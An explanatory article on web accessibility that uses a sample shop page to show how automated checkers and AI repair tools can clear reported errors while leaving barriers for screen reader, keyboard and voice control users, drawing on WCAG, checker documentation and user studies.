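# When AI accessibility fixes pass automated checkers but fail disabled users

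## How disabled people use web pages, and how pages are checked and repaired

Web accessibility is the practice of building websites that disabled people can use. Many disabled people use assistive technology, meaning software or hardware that changes how a person takes in or controls a page. Examples include screen readers, screen magnifiers, speech recognition software and selection switches, according to *Tools and Techniques*, a guide from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards. Other disabled people use ordinary settings such as larger text, a slower mouse pointer or captions.

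Whether any of this works depends heavily on the page's code. Since the 1990s, developers have used programs that automatically find some of the faults in that code. Newer tools, many built on AI, are advertised as repairing the faults too.

Take a small page from an online shop. It has a navigation menu of thirty links, a product photo, a box for the quantity and a control marked "Add to cart". The developer wrote it like this:

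```html
<nav><ul>
  <li><a href="/coats">Coats</a></li>
  <!-- 29 more links -->
</ul></nav>
<main>
  <h1>Wool scarf</h1>
  <img src="IMG_4471.jpg">
  Quantity <input type="text">
  <div class="btn" onclick="addToCart()">Add to cart</div>
</main>
```

The page works for a sighted shopper using a mouse. Styling makes the `<div>`, a generic container with no meaning of its own, look like a button, and clicking it adds a scarf to the cart.

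### From code to speech

When a browser loads this page, it turns the HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of objects representing every element, and draws the visible page from it. It then uses the DOM to build the accessibility tree, a second tree for assistive technology. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry in a widely used reference for web developers, lists four properties for each object in that tree. The role is the kind of object, such as a link or a button. The name is the text that identifies it, the state records conditions such as checked or collapsed, and a description can add further detail.

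The accessibility tree generally holds only what assistive technology needs, so it may omit elements that carry no meaning, according to the New Zealand Government's *Browsers, code and assistive technologies*. The browser passes the tree's contents to assistive technology through an accessibility API, an interface built into every operating system. Commands return through the same API. When someone says "Click Submit application", speech recognition software sends the browser an instruction to click the element with that name.

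The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* follows one element along this route. The developer writes `<button>Post Comment</button>`, which becomes an object in the accessibility tree with the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable", so a keyboard user can reach it. A screen reader then speaks "Post Comment button". The developer typed only the name, because the HTML element provides the role and makes the button focusable.

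The shop page fares worse. Exact wording differs from one screen reader to another, but the result is roughly this:

| Part of the page | Role | Name | What a screen reader speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu link | link | Coats | "link, Coats" |
| Product photo | image | none | nothing, or the file name |
| Quantity field | text box | none | "edit, blank" |
| "Add to cart" | none | none | "Add to cart", as plain text |

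The quantity field looks labeled because the word "Quantity" is right beside it, but nothing in the code connects the two. W3C's *Notes on ARIA Use in HTML* uses almost the same markup as its example of a field with a visible label and no accessible name. Some screen readers try to guess a label from nearby text. When the guess fails, a shopper who reaches the field hears that they can type there, but not what to type.

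How much these gaps matter depends on how people move around a page. According to Houston Christian University's *Screen readers don't read content like you do*, screen reader users rarely listen from top to bottom and instead use shortcut keys to jump between headings, lists, buttons and links, or open a list of all the links on the page. On the shop page, one keystroke takes a blind shopper past the menu to the heading "Wool scarf", but the keystroke for the next button finds nothing because the page has no buttons. A shopper who reads on line by line will reach the words "Add to cart" and may suspect that they do something. Several screen readers can send a simulated mouse click to plain text, so an experienced and persistent user might still buy the scarf.

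On desktops and laptops, most screen reader users rely mainly on one of three programs. In *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* (2024) by WebAIM, a nonprofit accessibility group at Utah State University, 40.5% of respondents named JAWS as their main program, 37.7% named NVDA and 9.7% named Apple's VoiceOver.

### The same page by keyboard, magnifier and voice

Many people who can see the screen cannot use a mouse. They press Tab to move from one interactive element to the next and Enter to activate it, and they rely on a visible outline around the current element to know where they are. W3C's *Input* also covers on-screen keyboards, eye tracking and sip-and-puff switches, which a person works by breathing in or out. On the shop page, the keyboard shopper presses Tab thirty times to get through the menu, reaches the quantity field on the next press, and leaves the page's content on the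 one after that. Tab never stops at "Add to cart" because the button is a `<div>`, which browsers do not put in the tab order. The page also has no skip link, a link at the top of a page that jumps straight to the main content. DWP's *Keyboard accessibility*, part of a manual from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, describes Pat, an illustrative older user who finds long menus tiring and is glad of a skip link.

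Magnifier users have a different problem, because only a small part of the page fits on the screen at high magnification. W3C's *Interaction* uses a pet supply shop to illustrate how much these users depend on visual cues to find their way. A magnifier user with a mouse can click the fake button like anyone else, but has trouble with layout rather than with roles and names, for example when a control is far to the right of the photo or a small "1 item added" message appears in a corner that is out of view.

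Voice control also relies on the accessibility tree. The DWP manual gives the example of Niko, whose tremor makes both a mouse and a keyboard difficult to use. Niko says "click" followed by a button's visible label, or "click button" to get a list of every button on the page. On the shop page that list is empty. "Click Quantity" may fail too, because the field has no name to match. Commands can also fail when a control's name differs from its visible label, so W3C advises developers to make the two match.

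### WCAG, the standard

The common standard for web accessibility is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview* lists four principles, which require content to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. The principles are divided into 13 guidelines, and the current version has 86 testable success criteria grouped under those guidelines. Each criterion has a level of A, AA or AAA, with A the most basic. A page conforms at level AA when it meets every A and AA criterion.

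The current version is WCAG 2.2, which W3C published in October 2023 and updated in December 2024. New versions add criteria and leave the old ones unchanged, except for one on parsing that W3C now treats as obsolete. A page that conforms to 2.2 therefore also conforms to 2.1 and 2.0. The International Organization for Standardization has also adopted 2.2. EN 301 549, the European standard that most organizations use to meet the European Accessibility Act, is still based on WCAG 2.1, but W3C expects the next edition to move to 2.2. A successor, WCAG 3.0, was still a working draft in February 2026, when W3C (2026) warned that the final requirements would differ.

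The shop page fails at Level A, the lowest level. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)* explains criterion 1.1.1, which calls for "a text alternative that serves the equivalent purpose", and the photo has no text alternative. Criterion 4.1.2 requires controls to have a name and a role that software can read, but the quantity field has no such name and "Add to cart" has neither. The page also fails criterion 2.1.1 because nobody can operate "Add to cart" from the keyboard. The long menu probably passes criterion 2.4.1, which asks for a way around repeated blocks of content, because the heading after the menu arguably provides one. However, that heading doesn't help a sighted person pressing Tab.

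### ARIA

HTML has no element for some of the things developers build, such as a set of tabs or a tree of folders that open and close. For these, developers can use Accessible Rich Internet Applications (ARIA), a set of attributes added to HTML to set an element's role, name or state in the accessibility tree. If a Mute button has `aria-pressed="true"`, a screen reader will report that it is pressed. ARIA can also mark part of a page as a live region, whose changes a screen reader speaks as they happen. With a live region on the shop page, a screen reader could announce that the scarf is in the cart. W3C's *WAI-ARIA Overview* lists version 1.2, from June 2023, as the finished standard and 1.3 as a draft.

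ARIA does not add behavior. If the shop's developer puts `role="button"` on the `<div>`, the accessibility tree will contain a button named "Add to cart" and a screen reader will announce it as one. Tab will still skip it, and Enter and the space bar will do nothing. The developer also has to add `tabindex="0"` so that Tab reaches the element, and write a script that responds to both keys. W3C's *Read Me First*, the opening page of its guide for ARIA authors, calls a role a promise that the developer has done this work. Its headline advice is "No ARIA is better than Bad ARIA", and it warns that ARIA can hide existing content. For example, an `aria-label` on a link replaces the link's visible text for assistive technology users.

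The first rule of ARIA is therefore to use a native HTML element wherever one has the right meaning and behavior built in. Steve Faulkner (2025), who wrote the rule, admits in *a11y freedom beaver* that it has no formal standing ("I just made it up") but argues that the case for it has grown stronger. Browsers now support the accessibility of native elements far better than they did when he wrote it, and HTML has gained elements for things that once needed ARIA, such as dialogs. Following this rule, the developer would repair the shop page's three broken parts without ARIA by writing a short description in the photo's `alt` attribute, wrapping the word "Quantity" and its field in a `<label>`, and changing the `<div>` to a `<button>`.

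### What a checker does

A checker is a program that tests a page against coded rules and lists the errors it finds. Three that come up often are axe-core, WAVE and Lighthouse. Axe-core is an open-source engine from Deque Systems, a company that sells accessibility services. WAVE is from WebAIM, and Lighthouse is from Google.

Deque's *Axe Javascript Accessibility API* describes a run step by step. The tester loads the page in a browser, so that the engine works on the page as rendered and not on the raw file, and then starts the engine. Each rule selects the elements that it covers, every image for instance, and tests them one at a time. The results come back in four groups:

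- violations, where an element failed a rule
- passes
- inapplicable rules, for which the page had no matching element
- incomplete results, which a person has to review

Axe-core reports each violation with the HTML that caused it and an impact rating of minor, moderate, serious or critical. Most rules are tagged with the WCAG version and level they belong to, while others test only for good practice. On its *axe-core* page, Deque promises zero false positives, bugs aside. The engine can put doubtful cases in the incomplete group, which helps Deque keep that promise. Axe-core doesn't test content that is hidden when it runs. If the shop had hidden its menu behind an icon, the tester would have to open the menu and run axe-core again.

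On the shop page as written, axe-core would report two WCAG violations, the photo without alternative text and the field without a label, and rate both critical. It would not report the `<div>` as long as the text contrasts well enough with its background. Axe-core checks contrast on almost every element, but it has no rule that tests for a generic container with a click script used as a button.

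WAVE also analyzes the rendered page and marks its findings with icons. SUNY Empire's *Checking Website Accessibility with WebAIM’s WAVE* lists the categories as errors, contrast errors, alerts, features, structure and ARIA. WAVE also gives a score out of ten. WebAIM (2024) defines an error as a barrier that has notable impact on users and is very likely to be a WCAG failure at level A or AA. WebAIM's *WAVE Help* states that "Only a human can determine true accessibility."

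Lighthouse turns its results into a single score out of 100, probably the number managers see most often. Google's *Lighthouse accessibility score* explains that each test, called an audit, either passes or fails and has a weight, mostly 10, 7 or 3, based on axe's impact ratings. The score is the total weight of the audits passed divided by the total weight of the audits that apply. Suppose the audits that apply to the shop page have a combined weight of 86. The page fails the audits for alternative text and form labels, which weigh 10 each, so it scores 66 out of 86, or 77. One unlabeled field lowers the score as much as twenty would. Manual checks do not affect the score.

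### Two ways to automate a repair

An overlay is a third-party script that a site's owner adds to the live site. Each time a visitor opens a page, the script changes it in their browser, leaving the site's own code as it was. It usually also offers a menu of settings for things like text size and color. On the shop page, an overlay might use image recognition to write a description of the photo, and give the quantity field a name. AudioEye, UserWay and accessiBe are among the best-known vendors.

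Source repair changes the site's own code, and a language model can now do the rewriting. A developer gives the model the page's HTML, often with a checker's list of errors, and gets corrected HTML back. Every later visitor then receives the new code. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviews 33 peer-reviewed studies of language models in accessibility work, including finding faults, writing content and repair. Most of the studies used WCAG as their reference. Their evaluation methods varied widely and often did not involve disabled people directly.

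Suppose an AI tool of either sort repairs the shop page, and axe-core then reports no violations. What can we conclude from that result?

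## Passing a checker, conforming to WCAG and being usable

The scan shows only that, when it ran, no element on the shop page failed any of axe-core's rules. People often take a clean result to mean that the page meets WCAG, or that a blind customer can now buy the scarf, but each of those claims needs its own evidence.

A page passes a checker when the checker reports no errors on it. Checkers differ in their rules, so a pass applies only to the checker and version used. A page conforms to WCAG at a given level when it meets every success criterion up to that level, and many of those criteria require human judgment. A page is usable when disabled people can complete its tasks with their own assistive technology and reasonable effort, which can be tested directly by watching them use the page.

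The shop page can pass a checker without conforming to WCAG, and it can conform without being usable. Suppose the AI tool writes a good description of the photo and labels the quantity field but leaves the "Add to cart" `<div>` as it was. Axe-core now reports no violations, but nobody can operate the control from the keyboard, so the page still fails WCAG at Level A.

Suppose a developer replaces the `<div>` with a real button and fixes everything else an expert auditor finds, until the page conforms at level AA. WCAG has no criterion about putting a price where customers would look for it, and the shop gives its delivery charge only at the foot of its "About us" page. A sighted customer skims four pages in a minute and finds it, but a screen reader user listens to parts of the cart, help and returns pages and may well give up.

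A page can also fail WCAG or a checker and still be usable. Ordinary text with a contrast of 4.4 to 1 against its background fails level AA, which requires 4.5 to 1, yet few readers could tell the two ratios apart. Some checkers also report errors where an expert finds nothing wrong.

### What a rule can and cannot decide

Axe-core's image rule reports a violation when an image has no text alternative and the developer has not marked it as decorative. The rule checks only the code, so a photo of a scarf with the description "blue mug" passes. To judge whether a description is accurate and suitable, a program would also have to look at the picture and know why it is on the page. On a shop page, the scarf photo needs a description of the color and weave, while in an article about the weaver it may need only her name.

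The same divide applies to most of WCAG. HTML5 Accessibility's *A Tool's Errand* (2025) classifies six of the 55 level A and AA criteria in WCAG 2.2 as fully testable by software and the other 49 as partly testable, which it presents as one tester's view. A program can detect that a video has a caption track or that a page has a title, but not whether the captions match the speech or the title fits the page. Even contrast is only partly testable, because a program often can't work out the background behind text on a photo or gradient and may miss the colors that appear when the pointer is over a link.

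Rule writers also leave some faults out on purpose. Many teams run a checker every time a developer changes the code, and a false alarm can hold up a release or lead people to ignore the tool. Wilco Fiers, who helped lead a W3C group on testing rules, wrote in a comment on a British government blog post, *What we found when we tested tools on the world’s least-accessible webpage* (2017), that a tool that allows fewer false alarms will overlook more violations. axe-core lists doubtful cases as "incomplete" rather than as violations, so a report of "no violations" may come with a long list of cases that nobody has looked at.

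Most checkers also examine a page in a single state, so they can miss failures that occur only when the page changes from one state to another. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng et al., 2026) gives the example of a dialog that has correct roles and labels but opens while keyboard focus stays on the page behind it. To detect this, a program has to press the key that opens the dialog and compare the page's state before and after.

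Their own checker does this. It presses keys at random, records the page's state before and after each action, and tests the record against rules written in Linear Temporal Logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. One rule requires that whenever a keyboard action opens a dialog, focus ends up inside it. Ge and colleagues tried the program on 31 websites modeled on real ones. Of its 309 reports, 274 (89%) were correct, and it found more confirmed failures than any of the checkers they compared it with. An alternative that used a language-model agent was correct in 57% of its reports. These figures don't measure how many failures the program missed, and the program can't judge whether a person can realistically complete a larger task, such as finding the delivery charge.

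### How much checkers find

Researchers evaluate a checker by comparing its reports with a list of faults it should have found, so the results depend heavily on where that list comes from.

*Benchmarking web accessibility evaluation tools* (Vigo, Brown and Conway, 2013) compared six checkers with expert audits of the same nine pages from three Australian websites. It measured each checker's coverage (the share of success criteria it tests), completeness (the share of violations it finds) and correctness (the share of its reports that are real violations). No checker covered more than half the criteria, and completeness ranged from 14% to 38%. Some of the more complete checkers had a correctness of only 66% to 71%, because a checker designed to catch more violations also raises more false alarms.

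Karl Groves, a consultant who has built testing tools, criticized the study in *Measuring the harm of flawed academic papers*. He pointed out that three of the six checkers did not test the rendered page, which is what people use. The experts each worked in their own way, some with automated tools, and the researchers themselves called the experts' count of violations an estimate. A colleague of Vigo's, who had chosen not to read the critique, restated the case for the study in *Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools Only Produce a 60-70% Correctness* (Bugs Become Features). The team had used four experts, including a blind user of assistive technology, and its data were open, so doubters could repeat the work with other pages and checkers.

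Groves is right that the figures are a poor guide to today's checkers, most of which test the rendered page. His complaint about the experts applies to nearly every measurement of this kind. Expert audits are the best measure available, but they are imprecise. Power, Freire and colleagues (2012), in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, cite an experiment in which 22 experts and 27 novices evaluated pages against WCAG 2.0. For half of the criteria, the evaluators did not reach 80% agreement on whether a page had a problem. The experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were not real.

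The accessibility team at the UK Government Digital Service (GDS) built a page with 143 deliberate barriers in 19 categories, from images without alternative text to flashing content without a warning, and ran ten automated checkers on it. Tenon found the most, 37%, counting errors and warnings, while Google's tool found 17%. Together, the ten checkers found 71%. The 42 barriers they all missed included links distinguished from other text only by color.

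The service kept adding checkers. Its results page, *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*, last updated in April 2018, lists 13 checkers and 142 barriers. The checkers found between 13% and 40% of the barriers, with axe at 29% and WAVE at 30%. A second column also counts barriers that a checker flagged for a person to judge, which raises FAE's share from 28% to 50%.

These percentages depend on which faults the team chose to plant. Fiers called the page unrealistic. Steve Green, another commenter, thought the results made the checkers look better than they are, because the page had no date pickers, tabs or scripted form controls. In his experience, these cause many of the serious failures and checkers handle them badly. Moore (2017), an accessibility official in Texas who replied on a mailing list, doubted that empty table cells, one of the planted faults, were a fault.

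Deque's *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* (2021) pools more than 2,000 audits of its customers' pages, none of which Deque had audited before. The audits cover over 13,000 pages or page states and 294,958 issues, some found with axe-core and some by hand. Axe-core found 57.38% of the issues, compared with the 20% to 30% that people in the field usually quoted.

### Why the figures differ

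In the same data, axe-core found issues under only 16 of the 50 A and AA criteria in WCAG 2.1, or 32%. This is much lower than the previous figure because the issues are concentrated under certain criteria. Low contrast alone accounted for 30% of all the issues, and axe-core found 83% of those.

The shop page shows how much a few common types of fault can change the percentage of faults a checker reports. Axe-core reported two of the original page's three faults, or 67%. If the shop then changed twenty of its menu links to pale gray text, axe-core would report 22 of 23 faults, or 96%. The percentage would rise even though the checker was no better, the page was worse, and a keyboard user still couldn't buy the scarf.

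Deque defends counting issues rather than criteria because a developer has to fix ten unlabeled fields more or less one at a time, so the number of issues better reflects the work involved. The issue count is a fair basis for a budget but a weaker measure of conformance, because a page fails whether it breaks a criterion once or a hundred times.

The list of issues is also partly out of date. The now obsolete criterion on parsing, 4.1.1, which required cleanly formed HTML, accounted for 34,488 of them, and axe-core found 90% of those. A later update to Roselli (2022), *What Does X% of Issues Mean?*, reports that Steve Faulkner told a conference that axe-core's share falls to 31% without the parsing issues. In Deque's own table, however, axe-core still found 138,105 of the 260,470 remaining issues, or 53%. The share drops to 37% only if the contrast issues are removed too. Contrast errors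 are real barriers for people with low vision, so there is no good reason to exclude them, but the headline figure depends heavily on them.

| Source | What the percentage is a share of | Share found or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Deque | All issues in first audits | 57% |
| Deque | The same, without parsing | 53% |
| Deque | The same, without parsing or contrast | 37% |
| Deque | A and AA criteria in WCAG 2.1 | 32% |
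| GDS | Planted barriers, each counted once | 13–40% (axe 29%) |
| Vigo and colleagues | Violations on nine pages | 14–38% |

The 57%, 32% and 29% figures are all for axe-core. GDS tested an older version than Deque did, but most of the difference probably comes from what each study counted.

When a vendor advertises that its tool finds a certain percentage of accessibility issues, readers rarely know what is being counted. Roselli asked people on Twitter what "issues" means in such claims, in what he acknowledges was an informal poll. Of the 206 who answered, 43% took it to mean WCAG success criteria and 38% took it to mean the tool's own list.

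More recent measurements also disagree. Fischer, Lundell and Gamalielsson (2025), in *Coverage of web accessibility guidelines provided by automated checking tools*, ran checkers on the websites of Swedish public bodies and found that the tools covered one sixth of all WCAG criteria. Most tools found a median of two or fewer violated criteria per site, but this is weak evidence of conformance because they tested so few criteria. Roselli (2023), in *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*, found almost seven and a half times as many issues by hand as the best free tool did, and these issues fell under three times as many criteria. He adds that nobody had checked his findings and that he may have been overzealous.

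Deque aims to automate accessibility testing fully. *The State of Accessibility* (Kumar and Barrell, 2025), a talk by the company's chief executive and its technology chief, included a "Journey to 100% Automated Testing" that ran from 0% in 2000 to 57% in 2024 and 100% in 2025. Coverage is growing more slowly than that. In October 2026 Deque announced that axe-core 4.14.0 would report, in every scan, any control whose accessible name does not contain its visible label, a fault that can stop voice control from working. In the 2021 audits, axe-core had found 32 of the 527 faults of this kind. Part of Deque's increase also comes from human testers, as Deque puts coverage at 80% when a tester answers a series of guided questions alongside the scan.

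### Checkers that use language models

A language model can judge whether a description matches its picture, which a fixed rule can't do. Several groups have tested how well this works, mostly with models that are now well out of date.

In *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation*, Kumar, Padath and Wang (2025) built a test set for PDF files, which are also usually checked by rule-based tools. They chose 35 scholarly papers, five for each of seven criteria such as table structure and reading order, and edited them so that each criterion had examples that passed, failed, lacked the feature or did not give enough information to tell. Experts validated these four labels, and five models from 2023 and 2024 then had to assign them.

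GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 85% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues found that the models could detect uninformative descriptions such as "Figure", whereas an ordinary checker verifies only that a description exists. Rule-based checkers remained better at technical checks. All the models had trouble with cases where the feature was missing or the information was insufficient, especially when judging alternative text. This is a weakness because a good auditor has to recognize when it can't reach a judgment.

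Results on web pages vary more. *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing* (van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o, with tailored prompts, found 88% of deliberately introduced violations while Lighthouse found 24%. The paper's own tool, a browser extension that sent parts of a page to a locally hosted version of Microsoft's Copilot, did much worse on two Dutch university web pages that experts had already audited by hand. It located 58% and 60% of the faulty code, but named the right WCAG criterion for only about a fifth of it. On each page, just one of its suggested improvements was fully correct.

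Two pages are a small sample, and some time had passed between the expert audits and the test. Planted faults are also probably easier to find than those on a working site, because researchers tend to plant clear examples. Newer models may well do much better, but even a model that assessed alternative text more accurately would still be checking the page against WCAG, and a page that meets WCAG can still be unusable for disabled people.

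### Conforming pages that blind people struggled with

Christopher Power and three colleagues at the University of York compared WCAG 2.0 with the problems blind people had when using websites. Thirty-two blind screen reader users took part, nearly all using JAWS. Each of the 16 sites was tried by ten participants, who attempted two or three tasks, such as booking concert tickets or finding information about council tax. They spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked and rated each problem they hit as cosmetic, minor, major or catastrophic. The sessions produced 1,383 instances of problems.

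The researchers then checked whether any WCAG 2.0 criterion clearly addressed each problem, and whether the page met that criterion. For 49.6% of the problems, there was no such criterion. For another 42%, there was one, but the page did not meet it. The remaining 8.4% occurred on pages that met the relevant criterion.

Many of the problems not covered by WCAG involved finding information. In 99 cases people found it somewhere they hadn't expected, and in 88 they confidently followed a link to a page that didn't have it. For example, one visitor to a museum's site found an object in the collection but not the room where it was on display. Slow pages accounted for 27 problems and broken links for 10.

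The 8.4% are in some ways more troubling, because the developer had done what WCAG recommends. Unclear link destinations caused 117 problems, and in 41 of them the page met the criterion on link purpose. Videos caused 31 problems. In 16 of those, the site had supplied a text version, which was enough to pass at Level A, but participants wanted a spoken description of the visuals.

Comparing whole sites gave a less clear result. The researchers had great trouble finding sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0. They found four and added three that failed Level A on a single fault. These seven sites did not have significantly fewer problems than the other nine. Power and colleagues concluded that conforming to Level A does not mean users will meet fewer problems.

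That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The totals in the paper's table work out to an average of 59 problems on the seven sites and 108 on the other nine. With only 16 sites, a gap that large can fail to reach significance. The tasks also differed between sites, and the researchers had audited only each site's home page for conformance. The study gives little support to the idea that conformance does nothing for users, but it does show that conforming sites can still have many problems. Even the one site that met level AAA had 51, six of them catastrophic.

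The study also bears on the dispute over denominators. Sites that broke a wider range of criteria tended to cause more problems for each user (a correlation of 0.54, excluding one extreme site), but the number of individual violations had no significant relation to users' problems. Fifteen sites are too few to be sure this holds generally. If it does, Deque's count of issues may reflect a developer's workload well but be a poor guide to a blind visitor's experience.

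Power and colleagues argue that an accessibility standard should cover problems such as broken links and badly organized sites, even though these annoy everybody and could be classed as usability problems. They take accessibility to mean that disabled people can use the web, whatever is stopping them, and WCAG already has criteria of the same general kind, such as those on helping users identify errors. They also cite *The relationship between accessibility and usability of websites* (Petrie and Kheir, 2007), in which six blind and six sighted people used the same two websites. Only about 15% of the problems were common to both groups, and on one of the sites the blind participants rated problems as significantly more severe.

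The small overlap weakens the reply, since most of the problems the blind participants ran into did not trouble the sighted ones. Removing the problems sighted users had would not have helped blind users much either. The exact percentage means little, because the study had twelve participants and two sites. Petrie and Kheir also found that participants and researchers broadly agreed on how severe a problem was, but neither group's ratings matched the priorities in the accessibility and usability guidelines.

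Older research on WCAG 1.0 supports this. In a 2004 investigation by Britain's Disability Rights Commission, people with a wide variety of disabilities attempted 913 tasks on 100 websites, and 45% of the problems they reported fell outside the guidelines. All of this evidence is old. Power's participants used Internet Explorer and Firefox on Windows XP, and W3C has since added criteria, mainly in WCAG 2.1 and 2.2, that will have closed some of the gaps. But WCAG still doesn't cover the largest group of problems it missed, which concern where a site puts its information.

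### Errors that hardly matter

A page can also fail a check without causing users any trouble, and the parsing criterion is the clearest example. Assistive technology once had to parse a page's HTML itself, so a stray tag could cause problems. It now reads the accessibility tree instead, and browsers correct most such errors while building the page. Nearly 12% of the issues in Deque's audits were parsing errors, and many of them probably no longer affected anyone when auditors recorded them. Those that did, such as a duplicated identifier that breaks the link between a field and its label, count as failures under other criteria.

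Power and colleagues moved three sites up to Level A although each had broken one Level A criterion, on identifying errors in forms, a single time. Users met 51 to 54 problems on each site, about as few as on the site that met Level AAA. But on one of the three, Digizen, users rated 31 of the 54 problems as catastrophic, against six on the AAA site. A site with one seemingly trivial formal failure may work well or barely work, and the number of faults doesn't show which.

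### Does clearing the errors help anyway?

There is still a case for a clean scan. Checkers such as axe-core report only faults they can identify reliably, so most detected errors are real barriers, and removing them helps people even if other barriers remain.

Much of the evidence supports that view. In Deque's audits, axe-core found 16,014 faults with text alternatives and 26,276 with names, roles and values, and a button without a name is a serious obstacle to anyone who can't see it. In Power's study, sites that broke fewer criteria also caused fewer problems. On the shop page, a proper description of the photo and a label on the quantity field tell a blind shopper what the scarf looks like and what to type, even though "Add to cart" is no better. Regular scans also help keep a repaired site in order. *Automated testing won't solve web accessibility* is critical of checkers as a way of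 finding faults, but recommends them for catching old faults that return.

How far the defense holds depends on the checker and on who is using the page. A third of the reports from some checkers that Vigo and colleagues tested were false alarms, so clearing every error would mean changing code that was not broken. Three criteria in Deque's table cover keyboard operation, Tab order and the visible outline that shows where the user is on the page. Together they accounted for 26,277 issues, of which axe-core found 234, less than 1%. Fixing everything axe-core reported would have done a great deal for people who need better contrast but almost nothing for people who navigate with the Tab key.

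The defense also depends on the assumption that removing the error removed the barrier. That is safe to assume when a developer notices the photo has no text alternative, looks at the photo and describes it. It is much less safe when a program makes the change to clear the error, because axe-core's report is the same whether the program describes the right scarf or the wrong one.

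## Markup that satisfies a checker and misleads the user

A program can clear a detected error without removing the underlying barrier, and it can also create a new barrier. Code that does either is checker-passing markup. Much of it changes an element's accessible name or role, so it helps to know how a browser determines the name.

### How a browser chooses a name

The procedure is in W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft. The browser starts with one element and goes through the possible sources of a name in a fixed order. Slightly simplified, the order is:

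1. `aria-labelledby`, which lists the ids of other elements. The browser collects the text of each one in the order listed and joins the pieces with spaces.
2. `aria-label`, a name typed straight into the attribute.
3. The HTML element's own labeling feature, such as `alt` on an image or a `<label>` for a form field.
4. The text inside the element, if its role allows this. Buttons and links can take their names from their text, but text boxes can't.
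5. The `title` attribute, which browsers usually show as a tooltip.

The browser uses the first source that provides text and ignores the rest. It skips an empty `aria-label` or an `aria-labelledby` whose ids don't exist on the page.

At step 4 the browser repeats the procedure for everything inside the element. If a button contains an icon with the alternative text "Basket", followed by the words "Add to cart", its name is "Basket Add to cart". Hidden elements normally contribute nothing, but if `aria-labelledby` points to hidden text, the browser uses it, so a control's whole name can be text that sighted people never see.

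ARIA comes ahead of everything the page displays. New Zealand Government's *Accessible names* gives this as a general rule: if an element can have a name and has either ARIA attribute, the attribute wins. Developers need this power to correct a bad name, but a browser can't tell a correction from a mistake. Suppose the shop's developer labels the quantity field properly, having copied the `<input>` from the site's search box:

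```html
<label>Quantity <input type="text" aria-label="Search"></label>
```

A sighted shopper sees the correct label, "Quantity", but a screen reader says "Search, edit, blank" because the field's ARIA name, "Search", takes precedence over the visible label. Axe-core reports nothing, since its rule on form labels requires only that the field have one.

A `role` attribute overrides an element's built-in role. W3C's *WAI-ARIA Authoring Practices 1.2* (2021) gives the example of a `<table>` with `role="log"`, which assistive technology users will not perceive as a table.

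Deque and WebAIM publish lists of what their tools test for, so anyone can work out what the tools should report about a given piece of code. Deque University's *List of Axe HTML 4.13 rules* covers the version of axe-core that Deque's browser extension adopted in September 2026, and WebAIM lists every item that WAVE can detect. WAVE does not count alerts or ARIA items as errors. An alert marks something a person should check, and an ARIA item only records that an attribute is present.

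### A photo described as "image"

```html
<!-- original -->
<img src="IMG_4471.jpg">
<!-- repair -->
<img src="IMG_4471.jpg" alt="image">
```

Both tools report the original as an error, and the repair clears both errors. A screen reader now speaks something like "graphic, image", so a blind shopper knows no more about the scarf than before.

WAVE does show an alert for this repair. The alert appears when the alt text is a file name, starts with "image of", ends with "image", or is on a short list of words such as "photo", "logo" and "chart", according to *Suspicious alternative text* (2026), the volunteer group Hack for LA's copy of WAVE's reference text. "Picture" is not on the list, so `alt="picture"` should avoid the alert too.

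In *AccessGuru*, Fathallah, Hernández and Staab (2025) call a missing attribute a syntactic violation and an attribute with meaningless content, such as the same `alt="image"`, a semantic one. They write that current tools, including WAVE, fail to identify semantic violations. That is too strong for `alt="image"`, which triggers an alert in WAVE, but a fixed rule can only recognize wording that someone has listed in advance.

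A tool can also clear the error with `alt=""`, which marks the image as decorative. The browser then leaves the photo out of the accessibility tree, and a blind shopper hears nothing between the heading and the quantity field. Axe-core accepts this, and WAVE lists it as a feature, its category for things that generally help. The change is arguably worse than the original markup, because a screen reader that reads out "IMG 4471" at least reveals that there is a picture, and the shopper can ask a friend or an image recognition program about it.

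Empty alternative text would be correct if a sentence beside the photo already described the scarf. On this page nothing does, so the photo needs a real description:

```html
<img src="IMG_4471.jpg" alt="Dark green wool scarf in a herringbone weave, with fringed ends">
```

Deque's paid browser extension includes image tests that a plain axe-core scan does not. W3C's *Axe DevTools Pro ACT Implementation* shows that the extension's guided image test, in which a tester answers questions about each picture, can report alternative text as "not meaningful". Deque automated that test in June 2026, according to its *axe DevTools Extension v4.131.2 Release Notes* (2026), and the notes for July mention AI analysis of images.

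### A button that does nothing when you press Enter

```html
<!-- original -->
<div class="btn" onclick="addToCart()">Add to cart</div>
<!-- repair -->
<div class="btn" role="button" tabindex="0"
     onclick="addToCart()">Add to cart</div>
```

Axe-core flags no problems in either version. The repaired version has an ARIA button with a name, which is all the rule for ARIA buttons requires. No rule on the list covers what happens when someone presses a key.

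The repair should remove WAVE's only warning about the control, even though the control still has no keyboard script. Hack for LA's *Device dependent event handler* lists the conditions for this alert, which flags scripts that may work only with a mouse. One condition is a click script on anything other than a link, a form control or an element with a `tabindex` of 0. The original `<div>` meets that condition, but the repair adds `tabindex="0"`. In place of the alert, WAVE would show two ARIA items, recording that the page has a button and a tab stop.

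Even so, the repair helps several people. A screen reader now announces "Add to cart, button", and its user can jump to the button with the next-button shortcut. Several screen readers turn Enter into a simulated mouse click, so many blind shoppers could now buy the scarf. Niko, the voice control user, can say "click Add to cart" or ask for a list of buttons and find it there.

The change does not help a sighted shopper who uses only the keyboard. Tab now reaches the control and an outline appears around it, but Enter and the space bar do nothing. The page still fails WCAG at Level A, and the shopper may reasonably conclude that the shop is broken or that the scarf is already in the cart.

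```html
<button type="button" class="btn" onclick="addToCart()">Add to cart</button>
```

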